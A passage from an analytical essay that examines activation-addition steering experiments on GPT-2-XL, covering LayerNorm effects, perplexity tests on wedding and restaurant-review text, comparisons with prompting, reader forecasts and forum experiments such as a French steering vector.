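Keeping half gives an angle of 45 degrees, and keeping 70% gives about 33 degrees. Turner's expectation was therefore geometrically wrong, regardless of how the vector affects GPT-2-XL. The reader, who calculated mentally and warned of possible mistakes, gave 60 degrees for half.

Geometry doesn't explain why adding 70% of the dimensions should work better than adding all of them. The team supposed that the next attention layer detects a wedding direction by multiplying each number in the stream by a fixed weight and adding up the products. If the direction is spread over all the dimensions, each additional one should on average raise the total a little, and the full vector should do best. The team therefore saw the peak at 70% as some evidence of axis alignment, meaning that the relevant information is concentrated in particular dimensions. They called their account "extremely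 detailed and made-up and maybe-wrong".

Another reader suggested that the full vector overshoots. At a coefficient of 4, adding 70% of its dimensions might bring the activations into the right region, while adding all of them might push the activations so far from normal that the model produces fewer wedding words. The reader proposed varying the fraction and the coefficient together. If overshooting is the cause, the fraction that produces the most wedding words should move towards 100% as the coefficient falls. If the last 480 dimensions contain something that reduces wedding words, leaving them out should help at smaller coefficients too.

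The team always kept the first dimensions in the model's own numbering, which adds to the uncertainty. Repeating the test with random selections of 70% of the dimensions would show whether those particular dimensions matter or only how many are kept. The word counts are firmer evidence than most of the other controls. The team had tried having another language model rate how much each completion was about weddings, but many of its ratings seemed bad. Counting nine wedding-related words is cruder but easier to check, though it can't distinguish a sensible story about a wedding from one word repeated over and over.

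### Very large coefficients

With a coefficient of 2,000, the anger vector is about two thousand times as large as the activations it is added to. The model still produced readable English, though the text soon became disjointed. After a prompt about a dead dog and a refused raise, it continued "I'm feeling" with "the stress of being denied a job because of it".

The explanation is LayerNorm, an operation that GPT-2-XL applies before every attention and feed-forward step and again before it predicts the next token. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the stream's 1,600 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the result a fixed length of √1600 = 40. It then applies a scaling learned in training. Because of the division, multiplying the whole stream by a constant makes no difference. For original activations *h*, steering vector *v* and coefficient *c*,

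LN(*h* + *c* × *v*) = LN(*h*/*c* + *v*)

As *c* grows, *h*/*c* shrinks towards zero and the result approaches LN(*v*). A coefficient of 2,000 therefore replaces the content of the edited positions with the steering vector, rather than sending enormous numbers through the model. A coefficient of 4,000 would have almost exactly the same effect.

A commenter explained that each later layer computes its output from the normalised stream, so the output has an ordinary size and barely changes the huge values it is added to. The predictions at the edited positions are therefore fixed from layer 20 onwards. The commenter confirmed this with the tuned lens, a tool that estimates the model's prediction from any layer. Attention also uses the normalised stream, so other positions receive signals of normal strength. Someone concluded in a reply that large coefficients should leave the text readable as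 long as later positions don't depend much on the edited ones.

The example fits that condition, because the edit covered only "Yesterday" and the comma after it, which add little to the rest of the prompt. But the completion is about stress and contains no obvious anger, so while it shows that the model can still produce coherent text after the edit, it doesn't show that the edit still steers the model.

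The sentence pair about talking constantly about weddings worked well at layer 20 with a coefficient of 4, but at 100 the model wrote "I don't know what i n the being of it", with several mentions of a wedding. The team said they didn't know why 100 failed here when 2,000 worked for anger. The size of the coefficient can't explain the difference, because after LayerNorm the vector has almost entirely replaced the original activations at both 100 and 2,000.

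One reader blamed the contrast pair. The two sentences are formally opposites, but a person who says "I do not talk about weddings constantly" probably talks about them fairly often. If the model represents the two sentences similarly, their difference might be an unnatural vector. At a coefficient of 4, this vector would be mixed with the normal activations, but at 100 it would make up nearly all of the result.

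The reply about later positions suggests another cause. The wedding sentences are long, so their vector changes every word in "I went up to my friend and said" except "I" and "said". The anger vector overwrote only two tokens near the start of a much longer prompt. Either cause would be enough to break the text. Adding the wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 to the start of a long prompt, and checking whether the text is still broken, could separate them.

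### Whether the controls support linear feature directions

The team concluded from these results that activation additions give strong evidence of "feature linearity". This is the idea that a network represents a concept such as love or anger as a direction in its activations, so that moving further along the direction means more of the concept.

Researchers often look for such directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. The team listed three weaknesses of probes. The network may not use the information that the probe finds, the probe may rely on a coincidental correlation, and someone has to supply labelled examples to train it. Steering avoids the first weakness because adding the vector changes what the model writes. Aryan Bhatt, who commented on the work, put the claim in symbols. Let *f* be the layers before the edit and *g* the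 layers after it. Then

*g*(*f*(*x*) + *f*(Love) − *f*(Hate))

resembles the normal output *g*(*f*(*x*)) but is more loving, and the same direction works for many inputs *x*.

The controls support part of this. Noise of equal size doesn't reproduce the effect, so the vector's direction matters as well as its length. The partial vectors still produce the effect despite pointing in moderately different directions, as expected if the next layers respond to the vector's component along some fixed line.

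If layer 20 had a single direction for anger, a vector made from " anger" and "calm" should contain much of it, but that vector had little effect at a comparable size. A larger coefficient also doesn't always give a stronger effect. On one prompt, more of the wedding vector produced fewer wedding words, and LayerNorm stops the effect from growing indefinitely.

In a footnote to the partial-vector experiment, the team cautioned that GPT-2-XL might not have a "wedding" direction at all. They had observed only that adding certain vectors reliably produces text that seems to people to be more about weddings, which "could take place in many ways". They encouraged readers not to settle on one explanation too quickly.

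Later work supports this caution. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes an experiment that began with a vector that made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in Python code. An algorithm then searched for vectors that had the same effect on activations in the model's later layers but were at right angles to every vector already found. Hundreds of them had very similar effects on the model's behaviour. A vector that makes a model write code therefore need not be the model's only direction for writing code.

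A commenter on that work proposed that one true direction might exist, with each of the vectors containing a little of it. This is unlikely, because the squared cosines between a given direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1. Eleven such vectors could each have a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction, but with 800 the typical cosine can't exceed about 0.035, which is hardly more than a random vector would have. Averaging the vectors should also have reinforced the part they shared, but the commenter later acknowledged that the averaged vector did not steer effectively.

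These vectors came from numerical optimization, so they may affect the network in unusual ways that ordinary text never does. The anger and wedding vectors came from real text, so they are more likely to involve directions the model normally uses. None of the controls tests this inference, which is based on how the team made the vectors.

Checking Bhatt's other condition, that one direction works for many inputs, requires testing many inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types steered in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Such frequent reversals are incompatible with a direction that means the same thing for every input, even if the average effect is as intended. The May 2023 controls that rely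 on completions used only a few prompts for each vector, too few to reveal this pattern. The comparison on dozens of prompts measured how much the anger vector changed the probabilities, but not whether the change was towards anger.

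## Token probabilities and perplexity under steering

Turner's team did measure the direction of the change for two other vectors, " weddings" minus a space and " worst" minus a space, by checking which text became more likely. These tests use the probabilities that the model assigns to existing text, so nobody has to judge completions or pick the best ones.

### Surprisal, perplexity and divergence

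The surprisal of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. If the model was certain of the token, its surprisal is zero, and the less likely the token was, the higher its surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the *n* tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If steering raises the last probability to 1/4, the perplexity falls to about 3.2. The perplexity ratio, the steered perplexity divided by the unsteered one, is then 0.79. A ratio below 1 means steering made the text more probable, though a single token can account for the whole change, as it does here.

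The May post describes perplexity as the average surprisal, without the exponential, so its ratios have two possible readings. If a ratio of 0.875 compares true perplexities, steering raised the probability of a typical token by about 14%. If it compares average surprisals, the rise would be about 55% for a text with an average surprisal of 3.5. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* gives the same ratios and defines them with the exponential, although the printed formula has a sign error. The 14% reading is therefore more likely, and the conversions below assume it.

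The team also used the KL divergence again, this time with the steered model first, so each token *t* contributes

*P*_steered(*t*) × ln [*P*_steered(*t*) / *P*_normal(*t*)]

A token contributes a lot if it is likely under steering and much less likely without it. A token that steering makes less likely contributes a negative amount.

### A single prompt

The team first added the " weddings" vector before layer 16, with a coefficient of 1, to the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a". They grouped the possible next tokens by how their probabilities changed:

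| Change under steering | Next tokens |
|---|---|
| Large gain | " wedding", " br" (which begins "bridal") |
| Gain | " friend", " family" |
| Little change | " great", " party", " big", " new" |
| Loss | " game", " show", " convention", " conference", " movie" |

The token " wedding" became the most likely, although the vector came from the plural " weddings". It contributed 0.781 to the KL divergence, while the next-largest contributor, " br", added 0.024. The other eight tokens in the top ten, which included " church", " ceremony" and " reception", each contributed 0.004 or less. The team described all ten as related to weddings. " wonderful" fits that description only loosely, but none of the ten looks like nonsense.

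The team's plot shows both tokens becoming more than ten times as likely. If the increase was exactly tenfold, the probability of " wedding" rose from about 3% to 34%, and that of " br" from about 0.1% to 1%. The contribution of " wedding" (0.781) is much larger than that of " br" (0.024) mainly because " wedding" was already a likely continuation of this prompt, not because the vector favoured it thirty times as strongly.

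The losses are also less informative than the gains, because probabilities add up to 1. If " wedding" gains 31 percentage points, the other tokens must lose 31 in total. More interestingly, " movie" and " game" lost probability while " great", " big" and " new" kept theirs. Someone can still go to a "big wedding", so steering seems to have preserved the probabilities of words that can come before "wedding".

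The team called this strong evidence that the edit was effective and not disruptive. It is strong evidence for this prompt, because a damaged model would probably have moved probability to tokens that make no sense after "a". But "wedding" is a natural word to follow the prompt, and the test covers only one prediction.

### Sentences about weddings and shipping

For a broader test, the team asked GPT-4 for a one-to-two-page summary of recent trends in the wedding industry and another on the shipping industry, then split both into sentences. They measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without the " weddings" vector, repeating this for all 48 injection layers with a coefficient of 1.

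| Injection layer | Wedding sentences | Shipping sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No improvement | Less probable |
| 1 to 8 | More probable | Less probable |
| 10 to 17 | More probable | About the same |
| Later layers | Effect fades towards none | About the same |

The team concluded that early edits "break the model" a little by making it repeat wedding words in place of other text. Edits in the middle layers made wedding text more probable without making shipping text less probable, as the team had wanted. The curves for Wikipedia descriptions of Macedonia and a vegan banana bread recipe had the same shape as the shipping curve.

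They then varied the coefficient from −1 to 4 at two of the layers. At layer 6, higher coefficients made wedding text more probable but sharply raised the perplexity of other text. At layer 16, the benefit for wedding text increased until the coefficient reached 3, with no harm to the shipping sentences. Above 3, the model began to get worse.

Subtracting the vector at layer 16 did not make wedding text correspondingly less probable. The team compared this to the top-right vector in the maze, which also worked in only one direction. In the maze, some effects could have been hidden because a probability was already near its limit. Measuring surprisal avoids this problem, because a fall in probability from 1% to 0.1% adds as much surprisal as a rise from 1% to 10% removes. The result therefore counts against a "wedding direction" along which the model can move equally well both ways, at least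 for this vector at this layer.

The team made the test stricter by measuring perplexity on separate sentences instead of the whole summary. They did this because the vector directly changes only the start of a text. In a long text, most predictions come from positions far from the edit, so an average over the summary could have hidden the damage.

The other choice, leaving out the predictions made at positions 0 and 1, made the evaluation more lenient. The edit doesn't change position 0 but does change position 1, where the team expected strange predictions. They argued that these predictions don't matter in practice, because a completion starts from the last position of the prompt, which the edit normally doesn't change.

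That reasoning holds for the " weddings" vector on an ordinary prompt, but not for every demonstration in the post. The conspiracy vector reaches the last token of its prompt, so the model generated the first word of that completion from the kind of position that the perplexity test excludes.

### How a vector can be effective and harmless at once

Adding an activation vector can make a model generate text about weddings without making it worse at predicting text about shipping. This may seem odd, because raising the probability of wedding-related words everywhere should lower the probability of the words in a sentence about container ships.

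Steering can have a large effect on the text a model writes while barely changing the perplexity of existing text. Suppose steering moves 1% of the model's probability to wedding words at every step, reducing the probability of all other tokens proportionally. Each token of a sentence about shipping then keeps 99% of its former probability, and the sentence's perplexity rises by only about 1%. But if the model writes a completion of 50 tokens, the chance that at least one of them is a wedding word is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Once a wedding word appears, the model tends to stay on the subject without further steering.

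This means that steering towards a topic doesn't have to do much harm, but a perplexity ratio near 1 can't establish that steering leaves the model's writing on other subjects alone. The test supplies the correct earlier words at every step, whereas a model generating text continues from its own words, so one mistake can lead to others. To check for this kind of harm, the team would have needed to generate steered completions of prompts about shipping and count how many drifted to weddings or stopped making sense.

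Most of the improvement on wedding text could come from one or two words per sentence. The team coloured each token by how much its probability had changed and found that the first wedding-related word in a sentence usually gained the most, sometimes more than fiftyfold. In a 30-token sentence, a fiftyfold gain on one token gives a perplexity ratio of 0.88 even if no other token's probability changes. The team reported a similar ratio for wedding text, 0.875, when they later compared steering with prompting.

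The model also receives each sentence without the rest of the summary, so it starts with no information about the topic except what the vector supplies. If the preceding sentences had been included, they would already have supplied the topic, and the vector would probably have helped less. This fits the team's observation that the *first* wedding word gains the most, since that word gives the model the topic for the rest of the sentence.

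Even so, the wedding sentences are evidence that the vector left the model's general language ability intact. Most tokens in these sentences are ordinary words such as "the" and "of". If steering had made the model predict a wedding word at every position, those words would have become much less probable and the total perplexity would have risen. "Couples" and "celebrations" also gained probability, so the effect extended beyond the word used to build the vector.

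The evidence comes from dozens of sentences in total, with only one summary about weddings. The team identified layers 10 to 17 as the best range from the curves for those same sentences. The Macedonia and banana bread texts confirmed that middle-layer edits do little harm to unrelated text, but the team had no second wedding text to confirm the benefit. GPT-4's prose also differs from the web pages GPT-2 learned from, which leaves more room to lower perplexity. The team acknowledged that lowering perplexity on the model's own training data would have been more surprising, and the later paper repeated the wedding test on a recreation of that data.

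Average perplexity can also miss damage to a narrow ability. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports one unexplained case, in which steered models became worse at predicting runs of null characters, a blank filler that sometimes appears in web data. This loss hardly matters, but testing on a shipping summary or a recipe would not have revealed it.

### Steering compared with an extra word in the prompt

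The control experiments had not shown whether a steering vector acts like an extra word in the prompt. To test this, the team ran the unmodified model with the token " weddings" in front of each sentence. For the steered run, they put a space there instead and added the " weddings" minus space vector at the space's position, before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1.

| Perplexity ratio | Activation addition | Extra word " weddings" |
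|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On wedding text, the typical token became 14% more probable with the vector and 12% more probable with the extra word. The team gave no margin of error, so it is unclear whether the difference is real. On other text, the vector made almost no difference, while the extra word made the typical token about 12% less probable. The team concluded that activation addition is not equivalent to inserting a token, and that it is slightly more effective and much less disruptive.

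The set-up allows a more exact description of the difference. The residual stream at the extra space depends only on the opening marker and the space itself, so it is identical to the stream that the team recorded for the subtracted half of the contrast pair. Just before layer 16, the edit gives

*h*(space) + 1 × [*h*(weddings) − *h*(space)] = *h*(weddings)

The same cancellation makes subtracting the cheese vector exact on the mouse's starting square. From layer 16 onwards, the activations at the edited position are exactly what they would be if " weddings" were in the prompt. The rest of the sentence attends to a space at that position in layers 0 to 15 and to " weddings" in layers 16 to 47. With " weddings" in the prompt, it attends to that word in every layer.

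In this experiment the vector inserted a token only into the last two thirds of the model, which explains why the two methods had such similar effects on wedding text. Hiding the word from the first sixteen layers removed almost all the harm to other text while keeping the benefit. This agrees with the test of injection layers, where edits hurt the shipping sentences before layer 9 but not at layers 10 to 17.

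A possible reason is that the early layers do more to combine neighbouring words. A sentence that begins with a stray " weddings" is ungrammatical, and the early layers may process the word as part of the sentence. By layer 16, the other words have already been combined, and the added word may serve mostly as a hint about the topic. The team could have tested this by prepending an equally stray word unrelated to either topic. If that word had also raised the perplexity of shipping text by about 13%, the cause would be the broken grammar and not the mention of weddings.

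The exact equivalence holds only when the coefficient is 1 and the vector is added to a space. It doesn't apply when the vector is added to one of the prompt's own words, as in the test of injection layers, or when the coefficient is 5 or 15. No single word in the prompt could produce the resulting states, so the team's objection that tokens can't come in multiples still holds for most of the demonstrations.

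The team wanted to know whether the " weddings" vector behaves like its own token, so they compared it with a prompt containing only that token. They acknowledged that this would be an unfair test of steering against prompting, because someone who wanted text about weddings would write a better prompt, such as "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot." Someone skilled at steering, they added, would also use a better vector. The result therefore doesn't show whether steering works better than a well-written instruction.

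### Restaurant reviews

The second vector, " worst" minus a space, was meant to make negative opinions more likely. The team used about 10,000 Yelp reviews of one Las Vegas buffet restaurant. They labelled reviews with one or two stars negative, three stars neutral, and four or five stars positive. They sampled 100 reviews from each class, split them into sentences, and gave each sentence the label of its review. They then measured perplexity with and without the vector, as they had for weddings.

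At almost every injection layer, the perplexity ratio was lowest for negative reviews, higher for neutral ones and highest for positive ones. The few exceptions were in late layers, where the ratio for positive reviews was slightly lower than for neutral ones, a difference the team considered noise. The order also held at almost every coefficient tested at layers 6 and 16. Injecting at very early layers made all the reviews less probable, and layers 6 to 18 gave the best results. In the middle layers, the ratio for negative reviews fell to about 0.96.

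Unexpectedly, after layer 4, the " worst" vector made all three classes more probable, including the positive reviews. The team considered it less precise than the " weddings" vector because it had a larger effect on text it was not aimed at. But because it improved the model's predictions for every class, they also took the result as evidence that it was not causing hidden damage to the model.

A simpler explanation for the general improvement is that "worst" is a typical word for a review. A sentence such as "We waited forty minutes for crab legs" gives little indication of what kind of text it comes from, so a hint that the text contains strong opinions would improve the model's predictions whether the reviewer was pleased or not. The vector would then carry information about both genre and sentiment. The genre information would improve predictions for all the reviews, and the sentiment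 information would improve them further for the negative ones.

If this is right, a " best" vector should also lower the perplexity of all three classes, but with the order reversed. The " worst" vector should leave the perplexity of text that isn't a review unchanged, or raise it. The post reports neither test. The lack of unrelated text is the more serious gap, because all three classes are reviews of the same restaurant. A vector that made the model treat everything as a restaurant review would have passed this test while harming its predictions on other text. The wedding experiment was better designed in this respect because it included text about shipping, Macedonia and banana bread, which have nothing to do with weddings.

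The consistent order of the classes is good evidence that the vector carries some information about sentiment. The effect is small, but the labels may understate it, because a negative review also contains neutral sentences and perhaps some praise. But negative reviews probably use the word "worst" more often than the others, and a higher probability for that word could account for part of the difference. The team showed how individual tokens changed in the wedding sentences, but not in the reviews. Repeating the measurement without the sentences that contain "worst" would show how much of the effect depends on that word.

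### The measured settings and the showcased ones

The tests covered two vectors, each made from a single word and a space. They did not include "Love" minus "Hate", the vector that opens the post, or any of the other nine vectors in its list of demonstrations. The wedding vector in that list comes from two full sentences, and the team used it at a different layer with a higher coefficient.

The harmless range for the " weddings" vector was roughly layers 10 to 17, with coefficients up to 3 at layer 16. Most of the demonstrations used settings where that vector did harm:

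| Setting | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Before layer 9, coefficient above 3 | "Love" − "Hate"; intent to praise |
| Before layer 9, coefficient of 3 | Christian evangelist |
| Later layer, coefficient above 3 | Anger; Eiffel Tower; dragons in Berkeley; people getting hurt; talking about weddings |
| Neither | Conspiracy; "Want to die" |

Eight of the ten demonstrations therefore used settings that the perplexity tests don't support, and support for the other two is uncertain. The "Want to die" vector used layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, but the team tested coefficients other than 1 only at layers 6 and 16. The conspiracy vector used layer 23, where the " weddings" vector had little effect.

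The team drew part of this conclusion themselves. After noting that coefficients above 3 harmed the model at layer 16, they wrote that some of their demonstrations had used larger coefficients and "probably did degrade capabilities". In the post's introduction, they claimed only that "appropriately configured" additions preserve the model's abilities. That summarizes the wedding test fairly, but a reader who has just seen the demonstrations could easily assume that they were appropriately configured too.

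The limit of 3 applies only to the " weddings" vector, so a demonstration with a coefficient outside the range didn't necessarily damage the model. Different contrast pairs give vectors of different lengths, so a coefficient of 4 could be a smaller change for one vector than a coefficient of 2 for another. Vectors also differ in how many positions they change, from one for " weddings" to most of a short prompt for the sentence pairs. Each of the other vectors would need its own measurements.

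According to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the team usually searched coefficients between 3 and 20 and layers between 6 and 24, so high settings were not limited to a few unusual examples. At layer 16, the " weddings" vector was already close to becoming harmful at the low end of that coefficient range. The paper also found that the "Love" vector works best at layer 6, and that " wedding" words appear most often in completions when the edit is at layer 6. The " weddings" vector also makes unrelated text less probable at that layer, so a user may have to choose between strong steering and undamaged predictions.

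Later measurements also suggest that a steering setting can't be assumed to be harmless. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) used the same ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity while steering a model away from text it had memorised. The average ratio was 2.17 for edits at layer 9, 1.80 at layer 20 and 1.79 at layer 31, so earlier edits again did more harm. Even at layer 31, steering raised perplexity by 79% on average, whereas the " weddings" vector at layer 16 left it almost unchanged on unrelated text. Because the purpose and the vectors were different, these figures can't be used to infer how "Love" minus "Hate" affected GPT-2-XL. Measuring that would require running the shipping sentences through the model with that vector at layer 6 and a coefficient of 5.

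## Forecasts, tests and objections from forum readers

Before publishing the maze results, Turner's team posted a questionnaire about the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 region and invited readers to record forecasts. These forecasts are useful because steering can look obvious in hindsight. After the May post on GPT-2-XL, readers also ran their own experiments and argued about how new the method was.

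### Forecasts about the maze network

The questionnaire mixed open questions with requests for probabilities. We can compare one reader's answers with what the team later reported:

| Statement | Reader's probability | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that the policy combines a part that pursues cheese and a part that pursues the corner | 70% | It did |
| A substantial number of channels after the first large block are easy to interpret | 70% | Eleven of the 128 channels at the layer studied track the cheese |
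| Some activation marks where the mouse is going, and changing it redirects the mouse | 50% | Channel 55 often works this way |
| The team will conclude that retraining is a more promising way to change cheese-seeking than editing | 60% | The team argued for editing |
| Edits can change what the mouse pursues without affecting its ability to solve mazes | 30% | Largely true of the two maze vectors |

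The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The reader scores 0.256 on these five statements, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. But the results in the last two rows are debatable, and without them the score improves to 0.143. With so few questions, the score depends more on how someone judges the unclear cases than on the reader's skill.

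The reader did better on the open questions. When asked which features of a maze would influence whether the mouse gets the cheese, the reader named the offset between the cheese and the region where it had appeared in training. This resembles the strongest predictor in the team's later regression, which was the cheese's distance from the top-right square.

The reader least expected how small an edit could be. The questionnaire asked what percentage of the activations someone would have to edit by hand to send the mouse easily to a range of destinations. The reader gave a 35% probability to the answer 10%, 15% to "not possible", and only 10% to the smallest option, 0.01%. The edit to channel 55 changes one of the 32,768 activations at its layer, or about 0.003%, and an even smaller share of the whole network's activations. But this edit doesn't fully meet the questionnaire's description,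 because the mouse often failed to reach targets in the bottom half of the maze.

One group of questions was about the network's estimate of future reward. For test mazes with the cheese anywhere, the reader gave a 30% chance that, at least half of the time, the mouse's most likely action at the decision square would be the one with the highest estimated reward. For mazes like those in training, the reader gave an 80% chance. The reader therefore expected the mouse to act against its estimates mainly where the cheese and the corner compete. Neither the March post nor the later paper by Mini and colleagues settled this.

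Forecasts like these protect readers from hindsight bias, because someone who wrote down 10% can't later claim to have expected the result. They are a weaker test of the team's own ideas, since the team probably wrote the questions after seeing some results. Turner had been looking for steering vectors since at least January. One question is whether a simple probe could recover the cheese's position at the same layer where the team made its edits. Another describes an activation that marks where the mouse is going, which closely matches channel 55. Such wording may also have given readers hints and raised their probabilities. Two of the statements in the table are about what the team would conclude, so readers were partly forecasting the researchers' opinions.

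Forecasts that an experimenter records just before an experiment are a better safeguard. Turner made several for his own experiments. He published his wrong forecast about shortened vectors in GPT-2-XL, so he could not easily present their success as something he had expected.

### Markets on language models

Martin Randall also created prediction markets about the language-model experiments on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In an appendix to the May post, the team used its results to resolve some of them. In principle, a market price publicly records what outsiders believed at a given time, but it means little if few people trade. Turner wrote that a market on larger models, still open after the May post, needed more liquidity.

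In the same comment, Turner shared some of the team's unpublished results on larger models. He reported that activation additions worked about as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, as on GPT-2-XL, or perhaps slightly better. GPT-J-6B was harder to steer, for reasons he didn't know. Disclosing this alongside his invitation to trade gave traders the same information he had, but it also made any later price less useful as an independent forecast.

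The team expected some people to reply that the results were unsurprising. In a footnote, they wrote that existing theory offered at best a vague expectation that steering would work. This expectation was based on the ideas that networks represent concepts as directions and that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off activations, leads networks to learn to correct internal errors. They thought the post should still shift the view of someone who already gave this hypothesis a 70% probability.

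How much the probability should change depends on how likely the results would have been if the hypothesis were false. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. If the results were three times as likely under the hypothesis as without it, the odds rise to 21 to 3, or 87.5%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to about 74%. The selected completions are closer to the second case, while the perplexity measurements could justify a larger change.

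### Whether the subtraction is needed

The team recommended building a steering vector from a pair of texts. Their list of failed edits included adding "Love" alone before layer 6 with a coefficient of 10. Subtracting the end-of-text marker instead of a word or a space also worked poorly. In *All of Arthur Conmy's Comments + Replies*, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy asked whether the team had evidence that pairing was better.

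He had a possible explanation in mind. Suppose every residual stream contains the same constant part *b*, so that *h*(*x*) = *b* + *s*(*x*), where only *s*(*x*) depends on the text. Then

*c* × *h*(*A*) = *c* × *b* + *c* × *s*(*A*)

*c* × [*h*(*A*) − *h*(*B*)] = *c* × [*s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*)]

Adding the activations for a single text also adds *c* unwanted copies of the constant, which could disrupt the model. Subtracting the activations for a second text cancels those copies, which would also explain why subtracting a space helps. But the team had used TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers, and he believed its default settings already removed the constant. If so, "Love" alone should work as well as the pair.

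He tested this by rating completions without knowing which vector had produced them, using a coefficient of 5 for both:

| Judged better | "Love" alone | "Love" − "Hate" |
|---|---|---|
| More loving | 15 | 12 |
| More coherent | 13 | 13 |

In several other trials he couldn't tell the two apart. The result in the first row could easily be due to chance. If neither vector were better, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time (a two-sided *p* of 0.7). One vector would have needed to win 20 of the 27 decided trials to pass the usual 5% threshold.

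The test is too small to show that the two vectors are equally good. Its results are compatible with "Love" alone being more loving in about 37% to 72% of decided trials, so the pair could still have a worthwhile advantage. One person also did all the rating. The results do make it unlikely that pairing makes a large difference at this coefficient.

The team's failed example used twice that coefficient, so the two results don't conflict. If there is a constant part, doubling *c* doubles the unwanted addition, and GPT-2-XL might tolerate five copies but not ten. Subtraction also removes whatever "Love" and "Hate" have in common, so the vectors may differ in length, and equal coefficients may produce edits of different sizes. A better comparison would scale both vectors to the same length, then rate them at several coefficients and on several prompts.

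Turner replied that pairs had worked better in early tests, probably with texts other than "Love" and "Hate", but that he had no "citeable experiment" to support the recommendation.

He also questioned the point about TransformerLens. The setting changes the weights without changing the model's predictions, so it shouldn't matter which software the team used. Conmy agreed that he had misunderstood the setting. This removes his reason for expecting TransformerLens to be free of the constant, but the constant may still exist. The setting subtracts the average of a vector's 1,600 entries, which LayerNorm would do anyway. A pattern of positive and negative entries that is the same for every text would remain after that subtraction.

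Another reader asked why the edit includes the opening marker's stream, which contains nothing about the steering text. This stream cancels when one text is subtracted from another, but with a single text the edit multiplies it by 1 + *c*. LayerNorm removes this factor, but later layers have less influence on the enlarged stream, so the edit could still have a small effect.

### A French vector from mixed sentences

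The team had also tried for about an hour to make GPT-2-XL switch to French, without success. In the attempt they published, they subtracted the activations for "My name is" from those for "Je m'appelle" and added the difference before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. One reader suggested using a text about someone from Quebec who often slips into French, and subtracting a text about an American who speaks only English. Another reader built a vector that worked to some extent on the much smaller GPT-2-small.

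The second reader took three random sentences from Wikipedia, translated them into French, and divided each English-French pair into matching phrases. A program then produced every version of each sentence that starts in English and switches to French at a phrase boundary. It added the activations of each mixed version with a coefficient of 1 and subtracted those of the fully English sentence.

With this edit, the model continued an English passage about a mayor of Detroit with text that looks like French, but most of it was meaningless and many of the words don't exist. To check whether the vector caused these errors, the reader also gave the unmodified model a French translation of the passage. It too wrote broken French, and it drifted into Spanish. The vector had shifted the model's output toward French, but GPT-2-small couldn't write French well even without the vector.

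Turner called the result "awesome" and tried the same additions on GPT-2-XL:

| Injection layer | Result in GPT-2-XL |
|---|---|
| 6 | Damaged text with a few scattered French words |
| 16 | A tendency to mention French and sometimes attempt it |
| 20 | A fairly quick switch to French |

These results suggest that the team's original attempt may have failed partly because it used layer 6, where the reader's vector didn't work either. The team may have tried other layers during its hour of searching, but it didn't publish any such attempts.

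The size of the edit made Turner more sceptical. The reader's program generated 56 additions, each with a coefficient of 1, so Turner compared the total to a single vector with a coefficient of 56. The edit still worked when each coefficient was reduced to 0.8, but not at 0.5. Turner estimated that edits of this size would make up more than 90% of the affected streams, overwriting the prompt at those positions instead of nudging the model towards French.

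The figure of 56 probably overstates the edit at most positions. A mixed sentence and its English original have the same beginning, so their activations are identical until the switch to French and cancel exactly. In a sentence with four phrases, for example, the French part can start at any of them. Only the fully French version leaves a difference at the first phrase, while two versions do at the second, three at the third and all four at the last. The edit therefore grows stronger along the sentence. If the 56 also counts additions and subtractions separately, there were only 28 pairs.

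After Turner's comment, the reader repeated the experiment on GPT-2-small with smaller coefficients. Values from 0.001 to 0.01 had very little effect, but between 0.02 and 0.1 the model switched in and out of French and invented French-looking names. If the coefficient applied to each of the 56 additions, the second range gives a total of about 1 to 6, which is within the range of the May post's demonstrations. Overwriting was therefore not necessary in GPT-2-small. The experiment does not resolve Turner's doubt about GPT-2-XL, where 0.5 per addition failed.

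He concluded that nobody had yet shown a model switching fluently to French and continuing to make sense, and that a test would need a model with better French. The experiment still suggests that contrast pairs should demonstrate the switch itself, as the mixed sentences do, rather than just give an example of French, as "Je m'appelle" does. Combining many pairs may also have helped by cancelling details of individual sentences. The team acknowledged that it hadn't yet tried averaging vectors for that purpose.

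### Praise for the method and objections to its name

Thomas Kwa gave the strongest praise, calling the post "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". He said it lowered his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. The team had thanked him in the post for feedback, so he was not a fully independent reader.

Kwa's reasons had more to do with the research directions the method opened than with its results. Ordinary training can change what a model does, but it treats the model as a black box. He thought intervening on activations would help researchers understand how a model combines concepts, and had already produced a wider range of effects than the slower work of tracing circuits one at a time. He explained that he didn't mean it was the largest single improvement over earlier methods.

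On 25 May he qualified his verdict, saying he now found reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, more impressive than activation editing for what it can get models to do. He still thought activation editing had opened more promising directions. He also doubted that anyone could make a far more capable system safe by adding a "be nice" vector, and said it was unclear whether the method would work in the situations where alignment needs it. The comment was therefore a judgment about the promise of future research, and gives little support to the claim that the method already controlled a model's goals.

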